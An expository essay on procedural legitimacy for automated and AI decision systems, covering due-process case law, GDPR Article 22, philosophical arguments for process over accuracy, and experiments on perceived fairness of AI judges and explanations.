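# Procedural legitimacy as a requirement for AI systems making consequential decisions

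## What procedural legitimacy means and where its requirements come from

Procedural legitimacy is the rightfulness a decision gets from the process behind it, rather than from the correctness of its result. Courts developed the idea long before computers existed, to control officials who could take away a person's property, licence or livelihood. Lawyers and legislators now apply it to AI systems, and to much simpler software, that help make consequential decisions, meaning decisions that change a person's rights or access to things such as work, credit, housing, benefits or care.

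*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes an invented but realistic case from Colorado. A sixty-year-old woman who receives food stamps tells a caseworker that she lost her apartment, spent two weeks at her sister's house and now lives on the street. Under federal law, homeless recipients can claim income deductions that may raise their food stamps, and a temporary stay of less than ninety days in someone's home does not disqualify them. The caseworker enters her answers into the state's benefits software, the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS). The software does not classify her as homeless and calculates her food stamps accordingly. The caseworker adopts the result.

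She can ask whether the answer was right, and on these facts it was wrong. She can also ask whether the office treated her properly by telling her which fact or rule led to the refusal and giving her a chance to respond. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. If she had been living with her sister for a year, the refusal might have been correct, but she still would have had no explanation for it. A caseworker might instead listen to her and write down careful reasons, but misread the ninety-day rule. The decision would then be wrong despite a decent process, and she could use the written reasons to find the mistake and challenge it.

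"Legitimacy" has two easily confused senses. In the normative sense, a decision or authority is legitimate if it is rightful, whatever people think of it. Calo and Citron (2021) use this sense in *The Automated Administrative State*. They argue that expertise and nimbleness justify the power of government agencies, so an agency that gives these up by automating undermines the case for its own authority. The other sense, perceived legitimacy, is people's belief that a decision or authority is rightful, and surveys and experiments measure this belief.

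Each can exist without the other. Suppose the woman in Colorado trusts computers, assumes that the software applied the law and goes home satisfied. Her belief doesn't improve the process. Citron warns that hearing officers also tend to presume that a computer system is infallible. In the opposite case, a claimant gets clear notice, a fair hearing and written reasons, but loses and stays convinced that the office was against him from the start. An agency that cared only about perceived legitimacy could sometimes get it by sending a friendlier letter, without improving the process.

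### Natural justice and due process

English common law has two old rules of procedure, which lawyers call natural justice. The first is that decision-makers must hear the other side, which means telling people the case against them and giving them a chance to answer it. The second is that no one may judge their own case.

The Court of Appeal in London applied the second rule broadly in 1968, in *Metropolitan Properties v Lannon*. A committee had set rents lower than an expert had suggested and lower than the residents had expected. The landlords objected that the father of one committee member, Mr Lannon, was negotiating his own rent with one of the landlords. The judges found no evidence of actual bias, but Lord Denning held that this did not matter, since reasonable people might think that Mr Lannon had favoured one side, and justice depends on confidence. Perceived legitimacy therefore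 matters in law, but the test is what a reasonable observer might think, not how the parties actually feel.

In the United States, the equivalent protection comes from the Constitution, which forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". For benefits, the leading case is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New York City residents sued over welfare payments that officials had stopped or were about to stop. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, though he said he did not use drugs.

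Under the procedure the city adopted after the first suits, a caseworker with doubts first discussed them with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed with the caseworker, the supervisor sent the recipient a letter giving the reasons for stopping payments. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file and could send in a written statement. If that official upheld the finding, payments stopped at once. The recipient could get what New York called a "fair hearing", in person before an independent state officer, only after payments had stopped. Recipients who won received back pay.

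New York's welfare commissioner accepted that recipients were owed a proper hearing at some point, so the dispute was about its timing and form. The Court held that they were owed one before their benefits stopped, mainly because people on welfare have nothing else to live on. An eligible recipient may be unable to afford food or rent while waiting for a later hearing, and having to search for both every day makes it harder to challenge the welfare office.

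| Element | What *Goldberg* required before welfare payments could stop |
|---|---|
| Notice | Timely and adequate notice, with the reasons for the proposed termination. The Court did not find seven days too short in itself. |
| Hearing | A chance to present evidence and argument orally to the person deciding, and to confront and cross-examine adverse witnesses. Recipients could bring a lawyer, but the state did not have to provide one. |
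| Reasons | A decision resting only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, with a statement of the reasons and the evidence relied on. A full legal opinion was unnecessary. |
| Impartial decision-maker | Someone who had taken no part in the determination under review. Earlier involvement in some other aspect of the case was not always a bar. |
| Appeal | Nothing new. New York already offered the later "fair hearing" and then review by a court, which is why the first hearing could be informal. |

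The city already gave notice and reasons, and the Court found no fault with either. The city's procedure failed because recipients could not appear before the official who made the final decision. The Court thought most recipients could not write well enough to make their case on paper, and a written statement cannot adjust to what the decision-maker finds important. The caseworker could not safely speak for them either, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against them. This reasoning reflects both rules of natural justice.

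Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would now have to keep paying people it believed ineligible, many of whom could never repay the money. The majority conceded that such payments were probably lost, but expected prompt hearings to limit the cost. Black also saw nothing in the majority's weighing of interests to show "what tomorrow's balance will be". That objection has held up better, since how much process a decision needs is still a matter of judgment, even after the Court recast the weighing as a three-factor test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

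Engstrom (2024) argues in *The Automated State* that American public law has never demanded anything close to full transparency from government, and that new procedural burdens can weaken an already cautious state. Well-funded parties also exploit such measures more readily than poor ones do. These are good reasons to be careful about inventing new procedures for AI, but they are weaker objections to established ones such as notice and a hearing. Engstrom's own examples include MiDAS, a Michigan system that wrongly flagged thousands of unemployment claimants for fraud and left them only a few days to respond. The judges of 1970 would have recognised this kind of failure of notice and hearing. Engstrom fairly adds that critics have cited this decade-old fiasco too often, and one notorious system cannot show how ordinary ones behave.

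### Deciding about one person and making a rule for everyone

American law distinguishes decisions about particular people, which lawyers call adjudication, from the making of general rules. A legislature can raise taxes, for example, without giving each person a hearing. The distinction comes from two tax disputes in Denver.

In the first, *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a group of streets and charged the cost to the owners of nearby lots. Owners could object in writing, and some filed long objections, complaining among other things that the charges bore no relation to the benefit each lot received. The city council set the charges without hearing the owners in person. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this denied them due process. They were entitled to support their objections by argument, "however brief", and if necessary by proof, "however informal" (Zoldan, 2023, *Due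 Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing*).

Seven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915). A state board had raised the assessed value of all taxable property in Denver by forty percent, again without hearing the owners, but this time the Court found no violation. Justice Holmes reasoned that when a rule applies to more than a few people, giving everyone a direct voice is impracticable, and that their protection lies in "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". He distinguished *Londoner* as concerning a small number of people, each exceptionally affected on individual grounds.

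The boundary between general rules and individual decisions is unclear even when no computer is involved. Zoldan cites a county that revised its zoning plan knowing that the change would block one person's plans. Although the revision was general in form, a federal appeals court held that this person was entitled to a hearing.

Software makes it harder to separate making a rule from deciding individual cases, because the same code contains the rule and applies it to each person. CBMS decided individual claims on individual facts, as in *Londoner*. But Citron reports that its programmers also altered more than nine hundred rules while translating them into code. They thereby made new policy for everyone on the system, apparently without meaning to.

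In the case of the woman with the sister, the caseworker may have misunderstood her two-week stay. A hearing can correct that error because it concerns one person. Or the programmers may have coded the ninety-day rule wrongly. Then every recipient in her position gets the same wrong answer, and a hearing that corrects her case doesn't correct the others. The reasoning in *Bi-Metallic* is little help to her, since it depends on voters having some power over whoever makes the rule. No legislator voted for the miscoded rule, no agency published it for comment, and possibly no one in authority knew it existed. She could not find out which kind of error she was facing, because the designers of CBMS had left out an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each result.

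Citron accepts that the old categories were never perfect, and Engstrom points out that individual challenges to benefits decisions have always done little to fix systemic problems. Automation makes these existing weaknesses worse.

### Kinds of automated decision system

How far a person can challenge a decision depends partly on what humans do in making it. A decision is solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved, as when an online lender's software refuses a small loan and no employee sees the application. A decision-support system produces output that a human uses to make the decision. In police facial recognition, for example, the software proposes a match and officers decide whether to make an arrest. Human involvement does not guarantee a correct decision. Engstrom describes the case of Robert Williams, who spent thirty hours in a Detroit jail before police realised that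 the system had misidentified him.

The Colorado example does not fit neatly into either category. It counts as decision support because a caseworker entered the facts and formally adopted the software's result, but she had no record that would have let her check how the software reached it.

The source of the system's rule also matters. In a system of hand-written rules, programmers turn a statute or policy into explicit conditions, such as paying a set amount if a household has a certain number of members and its income is below a threshold. Many benefits agencies still calculate eligibility this way. Someone with access to the code can, at least in principle, read the rule and compare it with the statute.

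To build a learned model, developers choose past examples and an outcome to predict. A training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical settings until its predictions fit the examples, so nobody writes the rule directly. Lenders use such models to estimate how likely an applicant is to default, based on the records of earlier borrowers. The lending policy is partly in the model's settings and partly in choices that may look merely technical, such as the score below which the lender refuses an applicant.

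A language model is trained on very large amounts of text and can take in and produce ordinary language. Some employers use one to summarise and rank job applications. The employer can state its criteria in plain English, but the model may apply the same criterion differently to two similar applicants. It can also produce a fluent justification that does not describe how it arrived at the ranking.

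How sophisticated a system is tells us little about how much harm it can do. The Michigan system was crude by Engstrom's account, and so was the algorithm that wrongly deprived families in Arkansas of disability benefits. This makes it hard to define which systems a statute should cover. Engstrom notes that a definition aimed at machine learning misses low-tech tools that governments have used for decades, while a broad one covers nearly everything a modern government does.

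### The European rule on automated decisions

The protections in *Goldberg* depend on what a person stands to lose, whether the official works from a paper file or a computer. European lawmakers instead wrote rules specifically for automated processing. France's 1978 data protection law barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's conduct on an automated profile, and barred public bodies and private firms from basing one on such a profile alone. It also gave people a right to know and dispute the information and reasoning used in automated processing when the results were used against them.

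Very few countries followed until 1995, when the European Union's Data Protection Directive required every member state to adopt a similar rule. Its Article 15 covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects on a person and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 to replace the directive. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The scope of those phrases is disputed. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the three exceptions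 to this right: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it.

Under Article 22(3) of the Regulation, an organisation that relies on consent or a contract must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

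Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judged Article 22 stronger on its face than Article 15 had been, but doubted that it would have much practical effect on automated profiling. Article 22 applies more widely than *Goldberg*, since it binds banks and employers as well as governments, but it gives weaker protection. Its three minimum safeguards do not include written reasons, and the human who intervenes does so "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation responsible for the processing, whose decision the person is disputing. The article's wording does not exclude an employee who helped make that decision, whereas *Goldberg* barred New York officials from reviewing determinations they had taken part in.

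## Whether process matters apart from accuracy

*Goldberg* and Article 22 both require organisations to give people some process, but neither settles what someone loses by getting a correct decision without it. That depends partly on what makes a decision correct, which is clearer for a food stamp claim than for a prison sentence.

### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) sorted procedures by whether a standard for the right result exists independently of the procedure and, if so, whether the procedure is sure to reach that result.

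Perfect procedural justice requires an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure guaranteed to produce it. For example, if several people want to share a cake equally, one of them can cut it and take the last piece. The others will take any larger slices first, so the cutter gets the most cake by cutting equal slices. Rawls thought perfect procedural justice was rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

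A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The defendant either committed the offence or didn't, but no set of trial rules can guarantee the correct verdict, so a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for a fair outcome. Rawls's example is gambling. If people freely place fair bets, meaning bets with an expected gain of zero, and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of cash is fair. The bets must actually be placed, so nobody can justify taking a neighbour's money on the grounds that a fair game could have had the same result.

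Benefit decisions are mostly imperfect procedural justice. Whether the woman in Colorado stayed with her sister for less than ninety days is a matter of fact, and the regulations determine what follows from it. Better fact-finding and software can bring an office closer to perfect procedural justice.

Credit decisions are harder to classify because they depend on both a fact and a policy choice. The fact is whether the applicant will repay, which the lender learns only later, and only for applicants it approves. The policy choice is how much risk the lender should accept, which no data about the applicant can settle.

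Guilt has a right answer, but the proper length of a sentence depends on what punishment is for, and people disagree about that. Even so, a fair procedure isn't enough to make a sentence just, since fifty years for shoplifting would be unjust however carefully the judge arrived at it. When a housing office draws lots among equally eligible families, the fairness of the result depends almost entirely on the draw, so a machine that could predict the winner could not replace it.

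### Four arguments for process

People give four reasons for thinking that a consequential decision needs a fair process as well as a correct result. Each reason is meant to be sufficient on its own.

1. Process corrects errors, because affected persons know things that are missing from the file.
2. Process respects affected persons as people who can answer for themselves.
3. Process makes those who hold power answerable to the people they govern.
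4. Process lets people plan around an institution's rules and hold it to account when it breaks them.

According to the argument from error correction, process is worth having only when it improves results. American courts often reason this way. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, quotes the Supreme Court's view that the function of legal process in fact-finding is "to minimize the risk of erroneous decisions".

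The argument from respect doesn't depend on results. Jerry Mashaw, an American administrative lawyer, wrote in 1981 that people need to explain and justify what they do, and that denying them the chance denies their self-worth. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe argued that the rights to be heard and to be told why are separate from any right to a different outcome, because officials who act on someone without consulting them treat that person as a thing.

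Huq is unimpressed by appeals to dignity, partly because the word is vague. A 2011 survey found that Supreme Court justices used it in five different senses. Hearings can also be humiliating in a way that a decision by an impersonal machine might not be. A claimant has to describe her failings to a powerful stranger, who may have only a few minutes for her and may dislike her.

Huq, however, is arguing against a right to a *human* decision. The objection is strong against that right but much weaker against requirements to give notice or reasons, because someone who would rather not plead with an official can still want to know why she lost. Huq also admits in a footnote to having no complete reply to the view that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on their taking part in it.

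Arguments about answerability start with concerns about power. In 2016, the legal philosopher John Danaher used the word "algocracy" for rule by algorithm. He worried that people would lose the ability to understand and take part in public decisions, even if the algorithms decided well.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that power over other people has to pass three tests, which concern what it is used for, how it is used and who holds it. Good results meet only the first. A wise and kind dictator fails the other two, and Lazar thinks this gives citizens good reason to overthrow him. Lazar also sets a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out whether those who govern them are following the rules and have the right to govern.

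Lazar imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables. A computer system picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter but has no way to prove the appointment. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give its constables authority. The example convincingly shows that people must be able to check who holds power. It doesn't show that every order needs an explanation, because a public register of constables would fix the problem.

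The planning argument comes from *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) and is based on an interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, adjust their behaviour to them, and challenge mistakes, especially in hierarchical institutions that they can't realistically avoid.

Vredenburgh gives the example of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. They all used personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal employment regulator.

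Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and they would have learned very little from the word "red". To contest a rejection, they would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job, which Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation. To do better next time, they would need a causal explanation of what tends to raise a person's score.

Explanations cost money, and Vredenburgh accepts that people have a right to them only if the cost is tolerable. Vredenburgh therefore proposes only that institutions describe their rules at a high level, with free experts to help people use the descriptions. Institutions wouldn't have to reconstruct every decision for every person. *No right to an explanation* rejects even this, arguing that in most cases people have no right to either the grounds of a specific bureaucratic decision or a higher-level account.

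### The case for accuracy first

The software failures that defenders of process often cite, such as those in Colorado and Michigan, tell us little about what a well-built system could do now. Current language models can read a long case file, apply written rules to it, answer questions about the result and draft reasons in ordinary English within minutes. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". An argument for process is weak if it depends on machines being bad at deciding cases, and it will lose more force as they improve.

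Human decision-makers are inconsistent. Federal judges in the United States once had to follow sentencing guidelines, which amount to a very simple algorithm. From 2005 the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from them. The studies Huq cites found that differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some found that racial disparities rose too. This is evidence about consistency more than accuracy, because judges who all followed the guidelines could all have been too harsh. Huq also cites direct evidence about accuracy, from studies of probation officers who overrode risk scores and made the predictions worse.

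Process is also slow and expensive. Caputo describes how the Environmental Protection Agency spent three years changing one number, the limit for fine particles in air. It had to process 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page preamble to the rule. A benefits hearing costs far less than a rulemaking, but an office may hold thousands of hearings with money it could have spent on making better initial decisions.

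Huq's most important argument is that a right to human review can increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 of them, or 2 percent, wrong. Human reviewers then recheck every decision. They correct 60 percent of the wrong ones but also overturn 3 percent of the right ones. This fixes 120 errors and creates 294, so the total rises from 200 to 374.

More generally, let *e* be the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and *s* the share of right decisions that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

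*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*).

As machines improve, *e* falls, and reviewers have to be more careful to do any good. In the example, they would help only if they changed fewer than about 1.2 percent of the right decisions to wrong ones.

The calculation changes if reviewers see only the cases that people appeal. Suppose that one appealed decision in five is wrong. Reviewers who correct 60 percent of those could wrongly overturn almost 15 percent of the right ones and still reduce errors overall. The effect on accuracy therefore depends heavily on who appeals. Huq expects wealth and education to influence this more than having a good case does. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents whose children rightly received low grades. If they lodge most of the objections, and fallible humans give in to them, the grades become less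 accurate.

Huq concludes that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one, and that audits of the whole system will usually do more good than reviews of individual cases. This position leaves room for process. Huq means the right to include due process, privacy and equality, and the arithmetic above applies only to procedures that can overturn a decision. Telling people why they were refused doesn't reduce accuracy unless it leads to bad reversals. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who are also optimistic about automated government, take a compatible view. According to the summary in Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), their *Regulating by Robot* (2017) sets out conditions under which agencies could use machine learning and still give reasons and face review.

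Huq also argues against demanding reasons on other grounds. Governments often act without giving any, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. And an algorithm's decisions already have reasons behind them, because its designers had reasons for building it as they did. The second point isn't much use to a claimant. The designers' reasons might justify a ninety-day limit in general, but she needs to know whether the office thinks she stayed for fourteen days or a hundred.

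### A system that is never wrong and never explains

Imagine a benefits office with a system that is always right about who qualifies. It answers yes or no, gives no reasons and allows no appeal. Suppose at first that everyone knows it is always right.

If an AI system's decisions were always correct, the error-correction argument for procedure would fail, because any successful appeal would replace a right decision with a wrong one. Claimants may still have to supply facts, but they could do that by filling in a form.

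When a decision is already correct, the argument from respect still supports giving the claimant reasons, but it no longer supports a hearing. A hearing is a chance to change the decision, and nothing the claimant could say should change a correct one. Holding a hearing anyway would be closer to an insult than a courtesy. But a student whose exam is marked perfectly and returned with only the word "fail" has a fair complaint. It is a fairly small one, and if explaining the mark somehow made the marking less accurate, many students would probably prefer the accuracy.

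Lazar considers a medical version of this objection, in which patients prefer a treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine is special because trials can verify that a treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get well. Governments and companies often can't offer the same assurances. This is a good reply about the real world, but the imaginary office's decisions are assumed to be verified. That leaves Lazar with the objection to the wise dictator, which will persuade only those who think equality between citizens matters apart from its effects.

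The argument from planning is stronger. A woman whom the system refuses needs to know whether she would qualify if she moved out on Friday, and a bare "no" doesn't help her. But she could plan just as well without an explanation if the office published its rules or let her put hypothetical cases to the system. Vredenburgh's causal explanations are similar in that they describe what generally produces an outcome and leave out the history of the particular decision.

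If we no longer assume that everyone knows the system is always right, the arguments from error correction and answerability both apply again, because someone has to be able to check whether it is. A system that never errs and one that errs in one case in twenty would send out identical letters, so claimants couldn't tell which they were dealing with. This is close to Lazar's example of a state that uses power for good ends but whose citizens have no way of telling whether it does so legitimately.

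Lazar holds that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and that a person who got the right result will often have no valid complaint of her own. An office could therefore satisfy much of the argument from publicity by opening its system to the legislature's auditors, without giving any explanation to a claimant it refused. Lazar doesn't recommend that, and elsewhere includes a person's chance to see the evidence and mount a defence among the requirements of procedural legitimacy. But publicity alone supports audits more strongly than it supports giving reasons to individuals.

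Caputo argues that much of administrative law is a proxy for checking whether an agency's decision is sound. Judges can't easily tell whether the agency got the science right, so they check that it kept a record and gave reasons. Some of that procedure would lose its purpose if better AI auditing tools let courts test the substance directly, which Caputo presents as a speculative possibility.

The thought experiment assumes that a right answer exists. For a criminal sentence, "never wrong" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a standard, and any choice is open to dispute. Even calibration, which sounds purely technical, is open to dispute as a standard. A risk score is calibrated if about 60 percent of the people it gives a 60 percent chance of reoffending do reoffend.

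A calibrated tool might label people either high risk, of whom 60 percent reoffend, or low risk, of whom 10 percent do. If 40 percent of people in one group reoffend and 20 percent in another do, the tool must label 60 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second high risk.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffend | 40% | 20% |
| Share labelled high risk | 60% | 20% |
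| Of those who would *not* reoffend, share labelled high risk | 40% | 10% |

The labels mean the same thing in both groups, yet a harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to get the bad label. Huq notes that designers of bail tools generally can't equalise all the common error measures at once, and regards this as a question of equity that accuracy can't resolve. More computing power won't resolve it either, because someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. The people affected by that decision have a strong claim to take part in it.

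Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions tend to rely too heavily on what can be counted, and that this changes the nature of the decision. A judge who sentences mainly by a reoffending score has in effect decided that sentencing is about predicting crime. Even if the score were perfectly accurate, the defendant could reasonably object that it measures the wrong thing.

Huq concedes most of this, arguing that machines shouldn't decide where there is no measurable quantity worth predicting or where the decision calls for moral judgment. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how many decisions are of that kind. Even a benefits case can call for moral judgment. In *Goldberg*, Juan DeJesus had something to say both about whether he used drugs, which was a question of fact, and about whether a man who didn't use them could reasonably refuse drug counselling, which was a judgment.

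### Whether private firms owe the same process

Huq deals only with governments. Lenders, employers and insurers have two obvious reasons to think that they owe people less.

One objection appeals to consent, since nobody has to apply for a loan and those who do agree to the lender's terms. Lazar, who is writing mostly about digital platforms, replies that consent counts only if people have a reasonable alternative. He adds that companies use the data people agree to share to draw conclusions about others, who agreed to nothing. The first reply also applies to loans and jobs, since someone who needs a car to get to work may have no reasonable alternative to borrowing.

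The other is exit. A borrower whom one bank refuses can try the next, while a food stamp claimant can't apply to another government. Exit protects the borrower, perhaps better than an appeal would, as long as the banks decide independently, but it stops working when they all use the same kind of test. Behm applied to one employer after another, as a market expects job applicants to do, and was given a personality test each time.

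Those who want to extend procedural requirements to firms argue that people depend on what firms provide. Vredenburgh's argument covers private institutions that provide goods people can't do without. It holds that job applicants are owed the information they need to compete on fair terms, which an employer can supply without hiring anyone. A firm might correctly point out that no particular employer owes people a job, even though they depend on having one, but this is compatible with Vredenburgh's claim. Vredenburgh leaves open how far the duty extends across the labour market.

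Those who think process matters apart from accuracy also point to concentrated power. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that American courts have used in decisions about defendants. If the chief executive of its maker, Northpointe, told the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, the change could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, a reach that no judge or local official has.

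Lazar partly accepts the objection that most firms don't govern anyone. Some companies do work that a public authority might otherwise do, such as enforcing copyright law online, and Lazar holds them to nearly the same standards as a government. Others only operate with society's permission, and the standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to them. On that view, a small lender with many competitors would have to meet much weaker standards than a company whose scores courts use to decide bail, and a lender that dominates its market would fall somewhere in between.

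Abiri, writing about perceived legitimacy, doubts that procedure can ever fully legitimise private power. Abiri observes that companies have copied the forms of courts, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove posts and publishes reasoned opinions. Such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but they can't justify the company's having so much power over public speech. That limit matters a good deal for a platform used by billions, but less to someone whose bank has confused her with another customer. She needs the bank to tell her what went wrong and correct it, regardless of who gave it the right to lend.

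## What experiments show about process and acceptance

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people accept a decision more readily when they think the process behind it was fair. The results show which parts of a process people notice and how much those parts matter to someone who loses. They can't settle what anyone is owed, because they concern perceived fairness and perceived legitimacy.

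### Evidence from human decisions

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, ran many of the first experiments. In one, students played a business game in which one side was tried for spying on the other. Even students who lost thought the trial fairer when each side presented its own case than when a neutral investigator gathered the evidence. In their 1975 book *Procedural Justice*, Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning control over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker considers. They argued that people will give up control over the decision if they keep enough control over the process, because they expect process control to help them win.

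Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this explanation in 1990 with students working on a task for which the experimenter set a target. Some students had no say, some gave their views before the experimenter set the target, and some gave their views only after hearing that it was final. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, as Thibaut and Walker would have predicted. But those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. Part of the value of a hearing therefore seems to come from being listened to, whether or not it changes the decision.

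Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later, and published the results in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Residents who thought the police and courts used fair procedures were more likely to regard them as legitimate, and those who regarded them as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws.

A fair procedure may do more to improve people's opinion of a court than to reconcile them to losing their case. In a 1985 study by Tyler, Kenneth Rasinski and Kathleen McGraw, people's views on whether an outcome was fair accounted for almost twice as much of the variation in their satisfaction with it as their views on the procedure did.

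### Hearings before an AI judge

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether a hearing still matters when the judge is a machine. Each participant read one short story about a man named John Smith, who loses in every version. Depending on the story, he fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, has to stay in jail before his trial, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the judge had weighed the factors. The stories described both kinds of judge as highly accurate. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.

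The first experiment had 1,710 American participants. The second had 5,086 and used only the bail story. In the second, having an AI judge instead of a human one lowered the average fairness rating by 0.58 points on a scale from 1 to 7. A hearing raised it by 0.29 and understandable reasoning by 0.30. The first experiment gave similar figures. A hearing raised fairness ratings about as much for the AI judge as for the human one.

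An AI judge that offered both a hearing and understandable reasoning scored about the same as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It is a fair argument for replacing a human process only where that process is already poor, such as one in which a judge decides on written submissions alone and gives no intelligible reasons. A human judge who offered both safeguards would still score higher than the AI judge.

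These effects are real but modest. A hearing raised fairness ratings by about a sixth of a standard deviation, and a human judge raised them by about a third. In the second experiment, the kind of judge and the presence of a hearing together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ratings. The choice of story mattered more. In the first experiment, participants rated the procedure that gave John a fifteen-year prison sentence more than a point fairer than the one that denied him a camera refund.

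Chen and colleagues also tried to explain why people rated the AI judge lower. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent, the sense that the judge understood John for 12 percent, and the sense that John had a voice for only 2 percent. If that is right, the gap might close as people see machines getting more decisions right. But the researchers acknowledge that the estimates depend on strong assumptions that the data can't verify. The data also date from September 2020 and March 2021, before most people had talked to a language model, so beliefs about what a machine can take in from a hearing may have changed a lot.

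### Reasons, real and empty

Early experiments on explaining algorithmic decisions gave mixed results. In 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues compared several styles of explanation and found that the style mattered mainly to people who saw more than one. For people who kept seeing the same style, differences between the decisions obscured any effect of the explanation. In a 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, small groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Explaining the division sometimes made it seem fairer and sometimes less fair, but letting the group adjust the result consistently made it seem fairer.

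*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) used a much larger sample of 4,250 adults, chosen to match the German population by age, gender and education. Participants read official decisions on a refugee's request to move, a child's daycare place and a student's application for a master's programme. Some decisions were signed by an official, and others stated that they were fully automated.

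The researchers also varied the reasons given. In the daycare case, one version of the letter refused the mother a place without giving a reason. A second added only the uninformative statement that the office allocated places under the "applicable regulations". A third listed the general criteria. The last two listed the criteria and also addressed her case. One gave the cause, that the daycare centres she had named had no free places. The other gave a counterfactual explanation, that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further from home.

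| What the letter added to a bare decision | Gain in fairness when a human decided | Gain when the decision was automated |
|---|---|---|
| A reference to "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Criteria and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Criteria and the cause of the result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The figures are points on a seven-point scale, averaged over the three cases. Reasons about the particular case helped most, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones. This reduced the advantage of human decisions from roughly half a point to about 0.2, which is encouraging for designers of automated systems.

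The first row shows a less comforting result: a sentence with no information in it made decisions seem fairer, whoever made them. In the university case, when a human decided, the empty sentence made the decision seem as fair as real reasons did.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) also tested explanations in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They showed 267 people the case of Kim, whose loan application a bank's system had rejected. Some participants saw how much each factor had counted and what would have led to approval, while the others saw only a list of the information Kim had supplied. The explanation strongly improved ratings of informational fairness, meaning how well the bank had informed Kim, but changed ratings of the procedure much less. It accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in informational fairness ratings that the other factors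 did not explain. People who knew little about AI seemed to gain the most.

### How much human involvement people want

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 American online workers about procedures for directing police patrols, admitting students and placing refugees. Participants rated each procedure without knowing how any case had turned out. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were:

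- 5.20 when a computer made a prediction and a human always did a separate analysis before deciding
- 4.89 when a human decided without a computer
- 4.84 when a human had the final say but usually relied on the computer alone
- 4.64 when the computer decided and no human could override it.

Participants liked the combination of human and computer best, partly because they expected it to be more accurate. They liked the computer alone least, but perceived accuracy doesn't explain why, since they rated its accuracy at 4.83 and the human's at 4.90, a difference that could be due to chance. This conflicts with the estimate by Chen and colleagues that beliefs about accuracy explain a large part of the penalty for machines. If Hermstrüwer and Langenbach are right, better predictions won't be enough to remove that penalty.

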